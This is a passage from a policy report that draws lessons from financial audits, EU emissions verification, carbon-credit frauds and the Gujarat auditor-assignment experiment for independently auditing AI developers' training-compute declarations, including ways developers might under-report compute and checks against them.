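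The audit committee also took over hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor, a job often done in practice by the executives whose figures the auditor was checking. This safeguard doesn't transfer very well to AI developers. Independent directors represent shareholders, who lose money when accounts are false. Shareholders in an AI developer might gain if the company understated its compute and avoided a cap, while the public bore the harm. A public authority has a better reason to want an accurate figure, so it should probably appoint the auditor. Researchers have tested outside appointment and payment of pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

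The duty to report on internal controls looks like the most useful model. Management must assess each year whether the company's controls over financial reporting work, and at larger companies the auditor gives a separate opinion on them. A developer's executives could likewise state that every chip reports to the job log and that nobody can edit the log without leaving a trace. The auditor could test both claims during the year, before anyone knows which runs will matter. If the executives faced prosecution for a knowingly false statement, they would have a reason to question their engineers closely.

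### What the inspectors found

Before 2002, American accounting firms largely policed each other. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the PCAOB to take over that job. The PCAOB annually inspects firms that audit more than 100 listed companies and inspects the rest at least every three years, according to its *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). In 2024 its inspectors visited 171 firms and reviewed parts of more than 800 audits.

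The headline measure is the share of reviewed audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it.

| Inspection year | All inspected firms | Big Four |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | 12% |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | About 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 39% | 20% |
| 2025 | – | 8% |

The first two all-firm rates come from CFO Brew's *Audit quality improved in 2024* (2025), and the earlier Big Four rates come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. The latest figure comes from Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026).

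The Center for Audit Quality, the profession's own body, points out in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that a deficient audit doesn't necessarily mean the accounts were wrong. The PCAOB reports that of the 18 audits inspectors faulted at EY's US firm in 2024, only one led a company to restate its accounts. This offers limited reassurance, because inspectors see the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures but have no direct access to its books or managers, so they often can't tell whether the accounts are wrong. Unlike a back-check, this kind of inspection doesn't measure the underlying figure again. A similar inspection of a compute audit could show that the auditor had skipped a test, but it would probably miss well-made false logs.

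The deficiency rates also overstate the problem in a typical audit, because inspectors mostly choose risky ones. At EY's US firm in 2024, they found deficiencies in 17 of the 48 audits they chose for risk and in only one of the other 16 they inspected. Selection would matter less for training runs if only a few dozen a year were large enough to need certification, because an overseer could then inspect every audit.

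Smaller audit firms did much worse. In 2024 the rate was 61% among firms that the PCAOB inspects every three years and that don't belong to the big international networks. Audits of brokerages also did badly. *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports faults in 66% of those inspected in 2025. The first accredited compute auditors may well be small, new firms too, so it would be optimistic to expect Big Four results from them.

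The Big Four's overall rate fell from 20% to 8% in one year. EY, whose own rate fell from 28% to 5%, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, Ho and Flook report. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds that chance produced the overall fall at 1 in 14,000, and suggests that the board or the SEC removed findings that inspectors had proposed. Its main evidence is that the four reports are dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. The post describes this as speculation about a confidential process. A change in the mix of audits does not obviously explain the fall, at least at EY, where in both years inspectors chose 48 audits for risk, 12 at random and four for special topics.

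Some research suggests that inspections improve audits. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017) found that after critical inspections, auditors gave more clients adverse opinions on their internal controls, and these clients deserved them. The auditors also charged higher fees. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) found that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news once public oversight began, which suggests that they trusted the figures more. Neither paper shows that inspections help auditors catch a client that is forging evidence, which is the case that matters for a moratorium.

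Clients seem to pay less attention to inspections than investors do. DeFond and Lennox cite earlier studies that found little evidence that American companies change auditors after a bad inspection report. This makes sense if a company wants a signature more than scrutiny, and an AI developer might want the same.

Inspections can also distort auditors' effort. Accounting firms run internal inspections, and *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* finds that audit teams can often predict them, work harder on audits due for inspection, and ease off after a good rating. An overseer of compute auditors could avoid this by inspecting every audit. If it inspects only a sample, it should keep the selection secret until the audits are finished.

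### The board's position in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC's chairman pushed out the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, in July 2025. In January 2026, the SEC replaced her with Demetrios Logothetis, a retired EY partner, as Ho (2026) reports in *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift*.

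The board's budget and enforcement also shrank. The SEC cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4% to $362 million and its chair's pay by 52%, according to CFO Dive. The board has approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent, and a five-year strategy in which it promises to detect poor audits faster (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). It brought 37 disciplinary actions against auditors in 2025, down from 51 the year before, and its penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

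More cuts could follow. In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that the board was considering deep cuts to its inspection staff, according to Going Concern's *Friday Footnotes* (2026). The following month the board proposed to stop requiring the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control, as Law360 reports in *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

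Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the PCAOB, with government approval of its standards and the power to revoke accreditation. The PCAOB's recent history suggests that the new body's legal form would matter less than who appoints its leaders and approves its budget. The PCAOB gets most of its money from a fee on listed companies and brokerages, which ought to protect it from politics, but the SEC approves the fee and cut it by 18.4% for 2026. An overseer of compute auditors would be safer if its fee were fixed in law and no single official could remove its board members.

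### Wirecard and the missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard processed card payments and was one of the 30 companies in Germany's main share index. It attributed much of its reported profit to business that partner companies handled in Asia, and said the proceeds, about €1.9 billion, were in trust accounts abroad. In June 2020, management announced that the balances were "highly unlikely" to exist, and the company filed for insolvency a few days later (Degen, 2026). About a quarter of its reported assets was missing, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

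EY's German firm had audited Wirecard since 2009 and given its accounts unqualified opinions. Because of double-entry bookkeeping, the fraud had left a large false cash balance in the accounts, which a bank confirmation should expose. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that between 2016 and 2018 EY had not asked the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money to confirm the balances. It had relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and the trustee supposedly managing the bank accounts.

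The trustee was a separate company, so its letters looked like outside records. But Wirecard had chosen it, and a trustee that takes part in a fraud can confirm whatever the client wants. By 2020 the money had supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines. When the banks eventually answered directly, both said the documents were false and Wirecard was not a customer. EY refused to sign the 2019 accounts and described the affair as an elaborate fraud in which several parties had conspired to deceive it.

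If a developer rents chips through a cloud reseller, an auditor of training runs could repeat the mistake by relying on the reseller's invoice, which is about as unreliable as the trustee's letter. The auditor should get the usage records directly from the company that operates the data centre, using contact details found independently.

In 2023, Germany's audit regulator, APAS, fined EY €500,000 and five individual auditors between €23,000 and €300,000 each. It also barred EY from taking on new audits of listed and other public-interest companies for two years, though the firm could keep its existing clients. The firm's fine was less than 0.03% of the missing money, so the ban and the damage to its reputation probably hurt it more.

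Lawsuits could cost EY far more, but they have moved slowly. Wirecard's insolvency administrator is seeking €1.5 billion, and in December 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice largely granted his demand to see EY's files, according to heise online's *Wirecard scandal*. The law firm SZA reads the ruling as establishing a general duty for auditors to show their audit files to the companies they have audited. Such a duty would help an AI developer sue its auditor, but an authority that relied on the audit would need its own right to the files, written into the law or the contract.

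Wirecard's shareholders are unlikely to recover much from the company itself, so EY is the more attractive defendant. Freshfields' *Wirecard insolvency* puts shareholders' claims against the company at about €8.5 billion, and Taylor Wessing puts all claims in the insolvency at about €15.4 billion. In November 2025, the Federal Court ruled that the shareholders' claims rank behind those of ordinary creditors.

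In early 2025, Bavaria's highest regional court excluded the claims against EY from the test case meant to settle common questions for thousands of Wirecard investors. dpa-AFX's *Wirecard scandal* quotes the investors' lead lawyer as calling the decision "one hundred percent wrong" and reports that he plans to appeal to the Federal Court. If the appeal fails, damages from EY would be a distant prospect, according to Heuking's *Auditor liability in the Wirecard case* (2025).

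Even a successful suit by Wirecard's investors would be a poor model for holding auditors of training runs liable, because those investors can measure their losses. If an auditor wrongly certified a run that broke a moratorium, there might be no one with a measurable loss, even setting aside the legal question of who may sue an auditor. A compute law would therefore have to set its own penalties.

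### Which compute records resemble a bank balance

Compute accounting is the nearest thing to double-entry bookkeeping for training runs, but it is a much weaker check. When Wirecard invented income, it also had to invent cash, which a bank could deny holding. If a developer relabels 28.8 million chip-hours of training as research, its total chip-hours stay the same and nobody outside the company holds a record that contradicts the new label.

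Cloud providers come closest to the bank's role of confirming figures for an auditor, at least for the number of chips and hours used. They charge by usage, so an independent provider would lose money by understating usage.

If the developer owns its data centres, the auditor could count the chips on site, much as financial auditors attend stock counts. The auditor would then know the developer's capacity but almost nothing about how it was used. The best outside record of use is still the power bill. Brundage and colleagues would give auditors access to a developer's compute allocation records, which would help, but those are also internal. A law could create a better outside record by requiring data centres to send usage readings straight to the authority, provided someone independent checked the meters.

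In the constructed fleet, 420 million chip-hours went on running models for customers. A developer could hide training by exaggerating that figure, but an auditor could partly check it against customers' payments. If revenue and the usual amount of computing per sale could explain only 350 million chip-hours, the other 70 million would be enough for two more runs the size of the declared one. Free users and the developer's own use of its models would make the comparison less precise, so a gap of that size would be a reason to look further.

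The developer's audited accounts can help show whether its declaration is complete, because undeclared chips still have to be paid for. At an assumed $30,000 each, 20,000 chips would cost $600 million, which ought to appear in the accounts as a purchase, a lease or a cloud bill. A compute auditor could ask the financial auditor for every payment of that kind and match each one to a declared cluster. A developer could defeat this check by putting the chips in a partnership that its accounts left out, as Enron did with its debts. The declaration should therefore cover computing that affiliates and partners carry out on the developer's behalf, whoever owns the chips.

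## Emissions verification in Europe and failures in other carbon schemes

Large factories and power stations in the EU calculate their own greenhouse gas emissions, and an accredited outside verifier checks the figures every year. This is one of the closest established parallels to certifying a training run declaration, because the verifier checks a physical quantity that the company calculated from its own meters and logs. Carbon schemes run by the UN, China and Germany used similar verifiers and had serious problems.

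### One power station's year

In the EU Emissions Trading System, a company must give up one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emits. Allowances cost money, so under-reporting emissions lowers a company's costs. In 2024 the system covered 8,704 industrial and power installations, 393 aircraft operators and 3,313 shipping companies, according to the European Commission's *Technical information* (2025).

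Before a gas-fired power station reports its emissions, the national authority must approve its monitoring plan. The plan sets out which fuels and meters the station will use, how it will convert meter readings into tonnes of carbon dioxide, and what it will do if a meter breaks. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018) sets the rules for checking the resulting report. It is cited here as it stood on 1 January 2025, and a later consolidated version dates from 22 June 2025.

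Approving the method in advance would help with compute too. In the constructed audit, the choice of counting rule could more than double the total, and a developer that chose its rule after the run would probably choose one that gave a low total. The verifier must still report any breach of the EU's monitoring rules, even if the authority approved the plan.

At the end of the year, the operator multiplies the gas it burned by a standard factor of about 56.1 kilograms of carbon dioxide per gigajoule and reports 561,000 tonnes.

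The operator also hires the verifier. Before accepting, the verifier must judge whether it has the right people and enough time for the job. The contract must let it charge for extra hours if the data are worse than expected. Compute audit contracts should include the same clause, because an auditor on a fixed fee loses money whenever it finds a problem that takes extra work, and auditors will probably find many in the first few audits.

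The verifier works out where errors are most likely, then follows the figures from the gas meter through the operator's software to the final total. It compares them with outside data, such as the gas supplier's bills, and repeats the calculation. If readings are missing, it checks that the operator's method for filling the gaps doesn't understate emissions.

The verifier must also visit the site to look at the meters, interview staff and check that the report hasn't left out a boiler or a fuel. The authority can approve skipping the visit, but not in the verifier's first year with the plant, after two years without a visit, or after major changes to the monitoring plan. The verifier can substitute a video call only in an emergency such as a pandemic, and must still visit in person as soon as possible.

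Verifiers can skip the site visit for some small and medium-sized plants that burn only natural gas and measure it with a legally controlled billing meter, so strong outside records can replace a visit. Few data centres should qualify for a similar exemption, because their electricity bills don't show how hard the chips worked or what they were used for.

The operator has to correct the errors the verifier finds. A reviewer who took no part in the work then goes through the file, and the verifier reaches one of four conclusions:

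- the emissions report is satisfactory;
- it contains material misstatements;
- the verifier couldn't get enough evidence;
- breaches of the monitoring plan leave the figures too unclear to vouch for.

The verifier must aim for reasonable assurance, so an operator can't choose the weaker, limited kind. If the verifier doesn't find the emissions report satisfactory, the authority makes its own cautious estimate of the emissions, which gives the operator a reason to cooperate.

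The operator normally submits the report and the verifier's opinion by 31 March and surrenders 561,000 allowances by 30 September. If it surrenders too few, it pays €100 for each missing tonne, adjusted for inflation, and still owes the allowances. In 2024 authorities imposed this penalty on 31 installations and 11 aircraft operators.

### How large an error is material

For installations that emit more than 500,000 tonnes a year, an error is material if it exceeds 2% of reported emissions. The limit is 5% for smaller installations, and the same rules apply to aircraft operators. The power station's limit is therefore 11,220 tonnes. A slightly smaller plant that reported 490,000 tonnes would have a limit of 24,500 tonnes, more than twice as much.

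That quirk does little harm, because in emissions trading the money a power station saves through an error and the damage to the climate are both proportional to the error's size. At an assumed price of €70 per allowance, an error of 11,220 tonnes would save the power station about €785,000, or 2% of its bill.

Compute thresholds lack that proportionality, and even under the stricter 2% limit, two runs of 10^25 FLOP could stay hidden in the hypothetical fleet.

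Another part of the EU's definition would suit compute better. An error of any size is also material if it could affect how the authority treats the report. For a training run, this would include any error that moved total compute across a threshold. Verifiers can also treat an error below the limit as material because of its nature and circumstances. With the same power, an auditor of a training run could treat deleted job logs as material even if the missing jobs were small.

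The European Commission's regulation also distinguishes errors from permitted measurement uncertainty. If a gas meter is as accurate as the rules require, its remaining imprecision isn't a misstatement. A compute law would need a similar distinction for utilisation. Without one, a developer could explain away almost any discrepancy as measurement noise.

### Who may verify, and who watches them

A verifier can't own the operator, belong to it or share its managers or finances. It can't verify a report if it or a sister company helped to write the monitoring plan or build the system that records the emissions. Financial auditors face a similar ban on designing a client's financial systems. Verifiers must also be independent of firms that trade allowances, because a trader could profit from knowing a plant's figures or influencing them.

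Conflicts of interest can arise in newer parts of the carbon market that these rules do not cover. Euronews' *Deloitte's role in EU carbon removal market questioned by watchdog* (2026) reports concern about the accounting firm's dual role there. The few firms that understand AI training would probably face similar conflicts, since developers will want their advice as well as their certification.

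The auditor who leads the work at an installation must take a three-year break after five consecutive years. For an aircraft operator, the break comes after six annual verifications. The firm can stay, but it must consider whether repeat business threatens its impartiality and take steps to reduce the risk. The operator continues to choose and pay the verifier.

The regulation also requires verifiers to be independent of the authority that enforces emissions trading. If a compute law had its enforcing authority appoint the auditor, it would need a different safeguard, such as letting the auditor publish its conclusion without the authority's consent.

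In each country, a national accreditation body licenses and supervises verifiers. A licence lasts at most five years and covers particular industries, so a firm that knows power stations can't automatically verify an aluminium smelter. Every year the accreditation body visits the firm's offices, reads a sample of its files and watches some of its staff at work. Watching the work is better than inspecting only the paperwork afterwards, as American inspectors of accounting firms mostly do, because an assessor at the plant can see whether the verifier asked to look behind a locked door. However, verifiers may be more careful than usual when they know they are being watched.

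The authority can demand the verifier's working files, a right that outsiders had to sue for after Wirecard's collapse. Each year it also reports problems with verifiers to the accreditation body, which must treat evidence of a breach as a complaint and respond within three months.

After a serious breach or repeated failures, the accreditation body must suspend the verifier or narrow its licence. It must withdraw the licence if the verifier deliberately gave false information, or if a court has found one of its top managers or verification staff guilty of fraud. These decisions take effect as soon as the verifier receives notice, although it can appeal. Immediate suspension matters even more for training runs, because a discredited auditor could otherwise keep certifying them for months during its appeal.

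### What the 2024 figures show

The European Commission's staff collected the following figures for 2024 from national governments. The Commission has since published its report on the 2025 carbon market, which InfoEUROPA's *Mercado europeo del carbono en 2025* (2026) lists with the date 9 November 2026.

| Measure, 2024 | Number | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiers accredited for installations | 94 | 23 countries |
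| Complaints about verifiers | 45 | Denmark, Germany, Romania, Spain |
| Breaches by verifiers, as authorities reported them | 50 | Bulgaria, Croatia, Finland, Ireland, Norway |
| Verifiers suspended | 1 | Romania |
| Verifiers with a narrowed licence | 2 | Denmark, France |
| Licences withdrawn | 0 | None |
| Verified reports from installations that authorities rejected | 37 | Belgium, France, Lithuania, Poland |

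Sanctions were therefore rare, and authorities rejected only about 0.4% of installations' verified reports. The low numbers could mean that verifiers do good work or that few people check it. France accounted for 30 of the 37 rejections, which suggests uneven checking, since French reports were probably not so much worse than other countries'. No country recorded both complaints and breaches, so governments may be classifying similar problems differently.

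National authorities vary widely in how closely they read reports that a verifier has already approved. Finland, Estonia and the Netherlands said they analysed every installation's report in detail, while Germany did so for 27% and Sweden for 5%. Eighteen countries inspected installations on site. These figures can't show how often verifiers approved false reports undetected, because none of them comes from a back-check, in which someone measures the same emissions again without knowing the verifier's answer.

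A compute authority that received only a few dozen declarations a year could afford to commission a second audit of several.

### The UN suspends its largest verifiers

The Clean Development Mechanism, set up under the Kyoto Protocol, let rich countries meet part of their climate targets by paying for projects in poorer ones. A wind farm in India, for instance, could earn a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide it was supposed to have avoided. Accredited firms checked each project's design, and later its claimed reductions, before a UN body called the Executive Board issued credits.

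In November 2008, the Board suspended the Norwegian firm Det Norske Veritas, then the largest verifier in the scheme, after a spot check at the firm's offices. Its concerns included the firm's internal reviews and the qualifications of the staff assigned. The Board suspended the British arm of SGS in September 2009 over similar weaknesses. In March 2010, it suspended the German firm TÜV SÜD and partly suspended a Korean verifier. Det Norske Veritas and SGS both got their accreditation back within about three months.

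Poor site access doesn't seem to have been the main problem, because the Board found much of what it needed in the firms' offices. The failures probably arose partly because project developers chose and paid the verifiers. Developers earned nothing until the credits arrived, and they could take their next project to a more accommodating firm.

The lack of outside records was a more fundamental problem. The number of credits depended on how much a project's region would have emitted without the project, which nobody can measure. Declared compute is much easier to verify in this respect because it concerns operations a training run performed, rather than what would have happened otherwise.

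Supervision was arguably the scheme's strongest part, even though it came late. The Board suspended the leading auditor in the market, a step that accounting regulators may hesitate to take after Arthur Andersen's collapse. The Board could do this because a suspension of a few months delays projects without destroying the firm. An overseer of compute auditors should also be able to suspend a firm, and should have enough other accredited firms to take over its work.

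### False coal tests in China

China opened its national carbon market in 2021, starting with power stations, most of which burn coal. Coal's carbon content varies between deliveries, so an accurate figure requires laboratory tests. Plants without test results had to use a default of 0.03356 tonnes of carbon per gigajoule, well above the true value for most coal.

This made a laboratory report very valuable. If a plant burned 10 million gigajoules of coal, the default would put its emissions at about 1.23 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. A test result of 0.027 tonnes of carbon per gigajoule would cut the reported figure to 990,000 tonnes, nearly 20% less, without the plant burning any less coal. In 2021, officials in Inner Mongolia exposed a company that had altered its test reports.

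In March 2022, China's Ministry of Ecology and Environment named four consulting, verification and testing firms that it accused of falsifying or distorting emissions data. It found altered test reports, fake coal samples and verifiers who had made only perfunctory checks.

Purchase and delivery records provided outside evidence of the quantity of coal, but not of its carbon content. The laboratory was a separate company, but it could test only the sample it received, and a plant or its consultant could send a false one. Verifiers could visit the plants, but the coal had burned by the time they arrived, so they had nothing to test unless a sample had been properly stored.

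In the Chinese case, provincial authorities organised the verification and could hire the verifiers themselves, which removed the most obvious conflict of interest. But the plants still paid the consultants and laboratories that produced the data. Appointing an auditor independently is therefore only a partial safeguard if the developer's own contractors write the logs that the auditor reads. The Gujarat experiment gives better evidence on how much the choice and payment of the auditor matter by themselves.

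Supervision was weak at first but has become stricter. In 2022 the ministry lowered the default to 0.03085, which reduced the reward for a false test, and began requiring plants to upload data monthly. National regulations that took effect on 1 May 2024 added penalties for firms that produce false tests or reports. They also bar a firm from both preparing and reviewing emissions reports in the same province.

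Monthly uploads are the easiest of these reforms to apply to compute. Every day, a developer could submit a hash of its job logs to the authority without revealing their contents, much as it could for its training data. The developer could still log false entries on the day, but it would have to decide to cheat before the run rather than after seeing the total compute.

### Germany's credits for oil projects abroad

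German fuel suppliers must reduce the greenhouse gas emissions associated with their fuels. From 2020 they could meet part of that requirement with credits from projects that cut emissions at oil production sites anywhere in the world, for example by capturing gas that operators would otherwise burn off. Many of these projects were in China. The German Environment Agency approved the projects, relying on reports from accredited verification bodies that the project companies had hired.

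The agency began receiving tips about irregularities in 2023, and by mid-2024 it suspected fraud in about 40 projects. Satellite images suggested that equipment at some sites was there before the project's supposed start, which would make it ineligible. The agency refused or withdrew credits for several projects, and the government stopped accepting applications for new projects from July 2024, well ahead of schedule.

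The most serious consequence for the verification bodies was a criminal investigation. In July 2024, Berlin prosecutors had premises searched and said they were investigating 17 people, including some at firms that had checked the projects. The searches do not establish guilt, and clients could have deceived the verifiers rather than colluded with them.

All four weaknesses were present in the German scheme, and the lack of site access probably made the others worse. The verifiers were supposed to visit the projects, but German officials had no right to inspect an oil field in China and struggled to get permission, so they could not easily check what the verifiers told them. The satellite images were a useful outside record, but the agency made serious use of them only after approving the projects. Project companies earned money from each credit, which gave them a strong incentive to choose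 an undemanding verifier.

The same difficulty would arise if a developer trained its model in a rented data centre abroad. Satellite images might show the building and its cooling equipment, but not which job was running inside. An authority could refuse to accept a declaration unless the host country had already agreed to admit the authority's inspectors. Under a moratorium, this condition should apply before the developer gets permission to train, because a carbon credit can be cancelled afterwards, but the developer would still know how to build the model.

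The EU is extending verification to factories abroad on a much larger scale. Since 2026, importers of goods covered by its carbon border charge have needed a verifier's approval to report a factory's actual emissions. The European Commission wants the accreditation rules to be consistent with those for emissions trading, but that alone won't give European officials the right to enter foreign factories.

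### Where fuel and compute differ

The emissions of a gas-fired power station in the EU are relatively easy to check because burning a gigajoule of natural gas releases about the same amount of carbon dioxide however efficiently the plant turns the heat into electricity. A verifier that knows how much gas the plant bought can calculate its emissions to within a few per cent without relying on the operator's records. The supplier charges for the gas, so it has its own reason to measure it properly.

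A chip-hour is less informative. In the hypothetical audit, the invoice left a threefold range of possible totals, and the power bill could not narrow that range much.

Coal is therefore a better comparison than gas. An outsider can confirm how much coal a plant bought, just as a cloud provider can confirm how many chip-hours a developer used. The verifier also needs the coal's carbon content to calculate emissions, and the compute auditor needs the chips' utilisation to calculate total compute. Both figures usually come from the company under audit or someone it pays. In the Chinese example, the default value was about 24% above the test result, and utilisation leaves much more room to cheat.

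A cautious default would partly solve the problem. If a developer couldn't produce reliable performance logs, the authority could assume 60% utilisation and count the run as 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP instead of the declared 4.1 × 10^25. This would give developers a reason to keep good logs, but China's experience suggests it would also give dishonest ones a reason to forge them. The default should therefore come with safeguards on how the chips record their performance and who can edit the logs.

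Compute accounting is simpler than fuel accounting in one respect, because chip-hours cannot be stored and the auditor has no stockpiles to measure. An emissions verifier has to measure coal stockpiles because a plant can buy coal in one year and burn it in the next.

Emissions schemes count a tonne of carbon dioxide whatever the electricity was used for, but a compute threshold usually applies to training a particular model and excludes answering customers' questions. An auditor therefore has to establish what the chips were doing, and can't do so from invoices or power bills. A law that capped all of a developer's computing would avoid this problem, because the auditor could calculate a ceiling by multiplying the number of chips by the hours and their peak speed. For the constructed fleet, that ceiling is about 3.2 × 10^27 operations a year. Such a cap would also restrict ordinary services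 to customers, so governments may prefer the harder task of checking individual runs.

Some of the EU's lesser-known checks would work well for AI training runs. For example, when one plant pipes carbon dioxide to another and both measure it, the verifier examines whether the meters' accuracy can explain any difference. Similarly, a developer and an independent cloud provider could each record the chip-hours for the same run, and the auditor could ask about any gap.

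Aviation has the best test of whether reports are complete. The verifier compares an airline's reported flights with air traffic data, including data from Eurocontrol, the organisation that coordinates air traffic across Europe, so an airline can't hide a flight just by leaving it out of its own records. No comparable list exists for training runs. The map of big computing clusters that Erben and colleagues propose would identify the hardware rather than the training runs done on it.

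## The Gujarat experiment on who chooses and pays the auditor

Most financial auditors and carbon verifiers are chosen and paid by the companies they check, but the failures described so far each had several causes, so it is hard to know how much this arrangement contributed. The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomised trial in which half the factories lost the right to choose and pay their pollution auditor. Independent engineers remeasured some of the pollution so that the researchers could estimate how often auditors reported falsely.

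### How factories bought their audits

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired a certified private firm, whose staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons. The auditors were supposed to sample the wastewater and chimney gases and send the results to the state's pollution control board.

The rules were strict on paper. The board recertified audit teams every two years, no team could audit more than 15 factories a year, and a firm had to leave a factory after three years. The board could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

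Audit prices were too low for many auditors to have been taking all the samples. Sampling and laboratory tests for a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, or $800 at the time. Factories reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, and people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000. The board considered the reports unreliable and gave them little more than a formal review. A compute authority could check for fees too low to cover the work by asking auditors to disclose their fees and hours.

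### What the researchers changed

The sample was all 473 eligible small and medium-sized factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them in textiles. The researchers randomly placed 233 in a new system and left 240 in the old one. For the first group, they changed four things:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover a proper audit and a small profit.
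- They sent engineers from independent colleges to back-check a random 20% of the readings. The engineers arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the worst quarter 35,000.

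Late in the second year, the engineers also back-checked a sample of factories in the old system, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare the two groups.

### What the auditors reported

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
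| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

The first row is the gap between the share of readings within the limit in audits and the share in back-checks. "Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.

Particulates, the fine dust in chimney gases, show the pattern most clearly. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit, while back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors seem to have picked figures just below the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. The new system reduced this clustering but did not end it.

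Clustering alone would not have proved fraud, because a factory might save money by cleaning its emissions just enough to comply. The back-checks ruled out that explanation. An innocent explanation is much more plausible for compute, since a developer can plan a run to finish at 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP by choosing how many tokens to use. A group of declarations just under a threshold would therefore be a good reason to check those runs more closely, but poor evidence that anyone had lied.

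Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, including 15 in the second year. When the researchers compared each firm with itself, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at factories in the new system. The improvement didn't come just from firms that were already more honest joining the trial. This is a problem for any scheme that relies mainly on accreditation, because an accredited firm's truthfulness could depend on the arrangement it works under.

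### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary) lower in the group under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

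A few very dirty factories in the old system account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They think the extreme readings were genuine, because those factories had long records of violations.

The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The dirtiest factories cleaned up, while those slightly over the limit mostly did not, probably because of how the board punished violations. The board threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit. Honest audits might similarly do little to stop developers from slightly exceeding a compute cap if the authority punished only flagrant breaches.

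### Which change made the difference

The trial shows that the main changes worked as a package for two years in one industry-heavy part of Gujarat. It doesn't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them together and the sample was too small to test each one separately.

Two results hint at what the individual parts did. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations in the new system just as bonus pay for accuracy began, with no similar jump in the old one. That suggests the bonus helped, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors in the old system also reported more accurately after a recent back-check of one of their clients, which suggests they realised someone might check their other work.

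The researchers also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher pay and go on inventing readings. If auditors were back-checked but not randomly assigned, factories would still hire them, so they would still have a reason to seem lenient. Randomly assigned auditors paid the old price could not afford the laboratory tests. The experiment did not test this reasoning, but the reasoning is a good argument against copying only the cheapest part.

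The longer-term effects are uncertain. The researchers acknowledge that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300.

### What later evidence adds

Gujarat adopted much of the package. 3ie (2019), a funder of the research, reports that the board approved random assignment, a fixed fee and academic rechecks of audits in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015. J-PAL reports that factories now pay the fee themselves and that software picks the auditor, so that neither factories nor officials have a say. It gives no figures for the accuracy of audits since then. Repeating the original back-checks would be very useful, because schemes often work better when researchers run them.

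In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national audit rules that also require random assignment of auditors. The rules leave fees to later guidelines, and one clause still refers to audits that the company assigns. If companies can use that clause to meet their legal duties, they could go back to choosing their auditors.

Research on supply chains suggests that who pays the auditor matters, though perhaps less than the Gujarat results imply. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers' factories, all conducted by one large auditing firm. Audits found 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid than when the buyer did, or about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5. The gap may be modest partly because the buyer nearly always decided who would pay, so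 a supplier that paid had less control than a factory in Gujarat. If so, choosing the auditor may matter more than paying for the audit.

Teams also reported 4% fewer violations if one member had audited the supplier before. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the firm's courses reported about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. Mixed teams of men and women reported 7% more than all-male teams. Short and colleagues counted reported violations rather than true ones, and they did not assign auditors or payers at random, so their findings are weaker than the Gujarat experiment's. They suggest that an authority should rotate individual auditors and train them well, even if it has already dealt with how auditors are paid.

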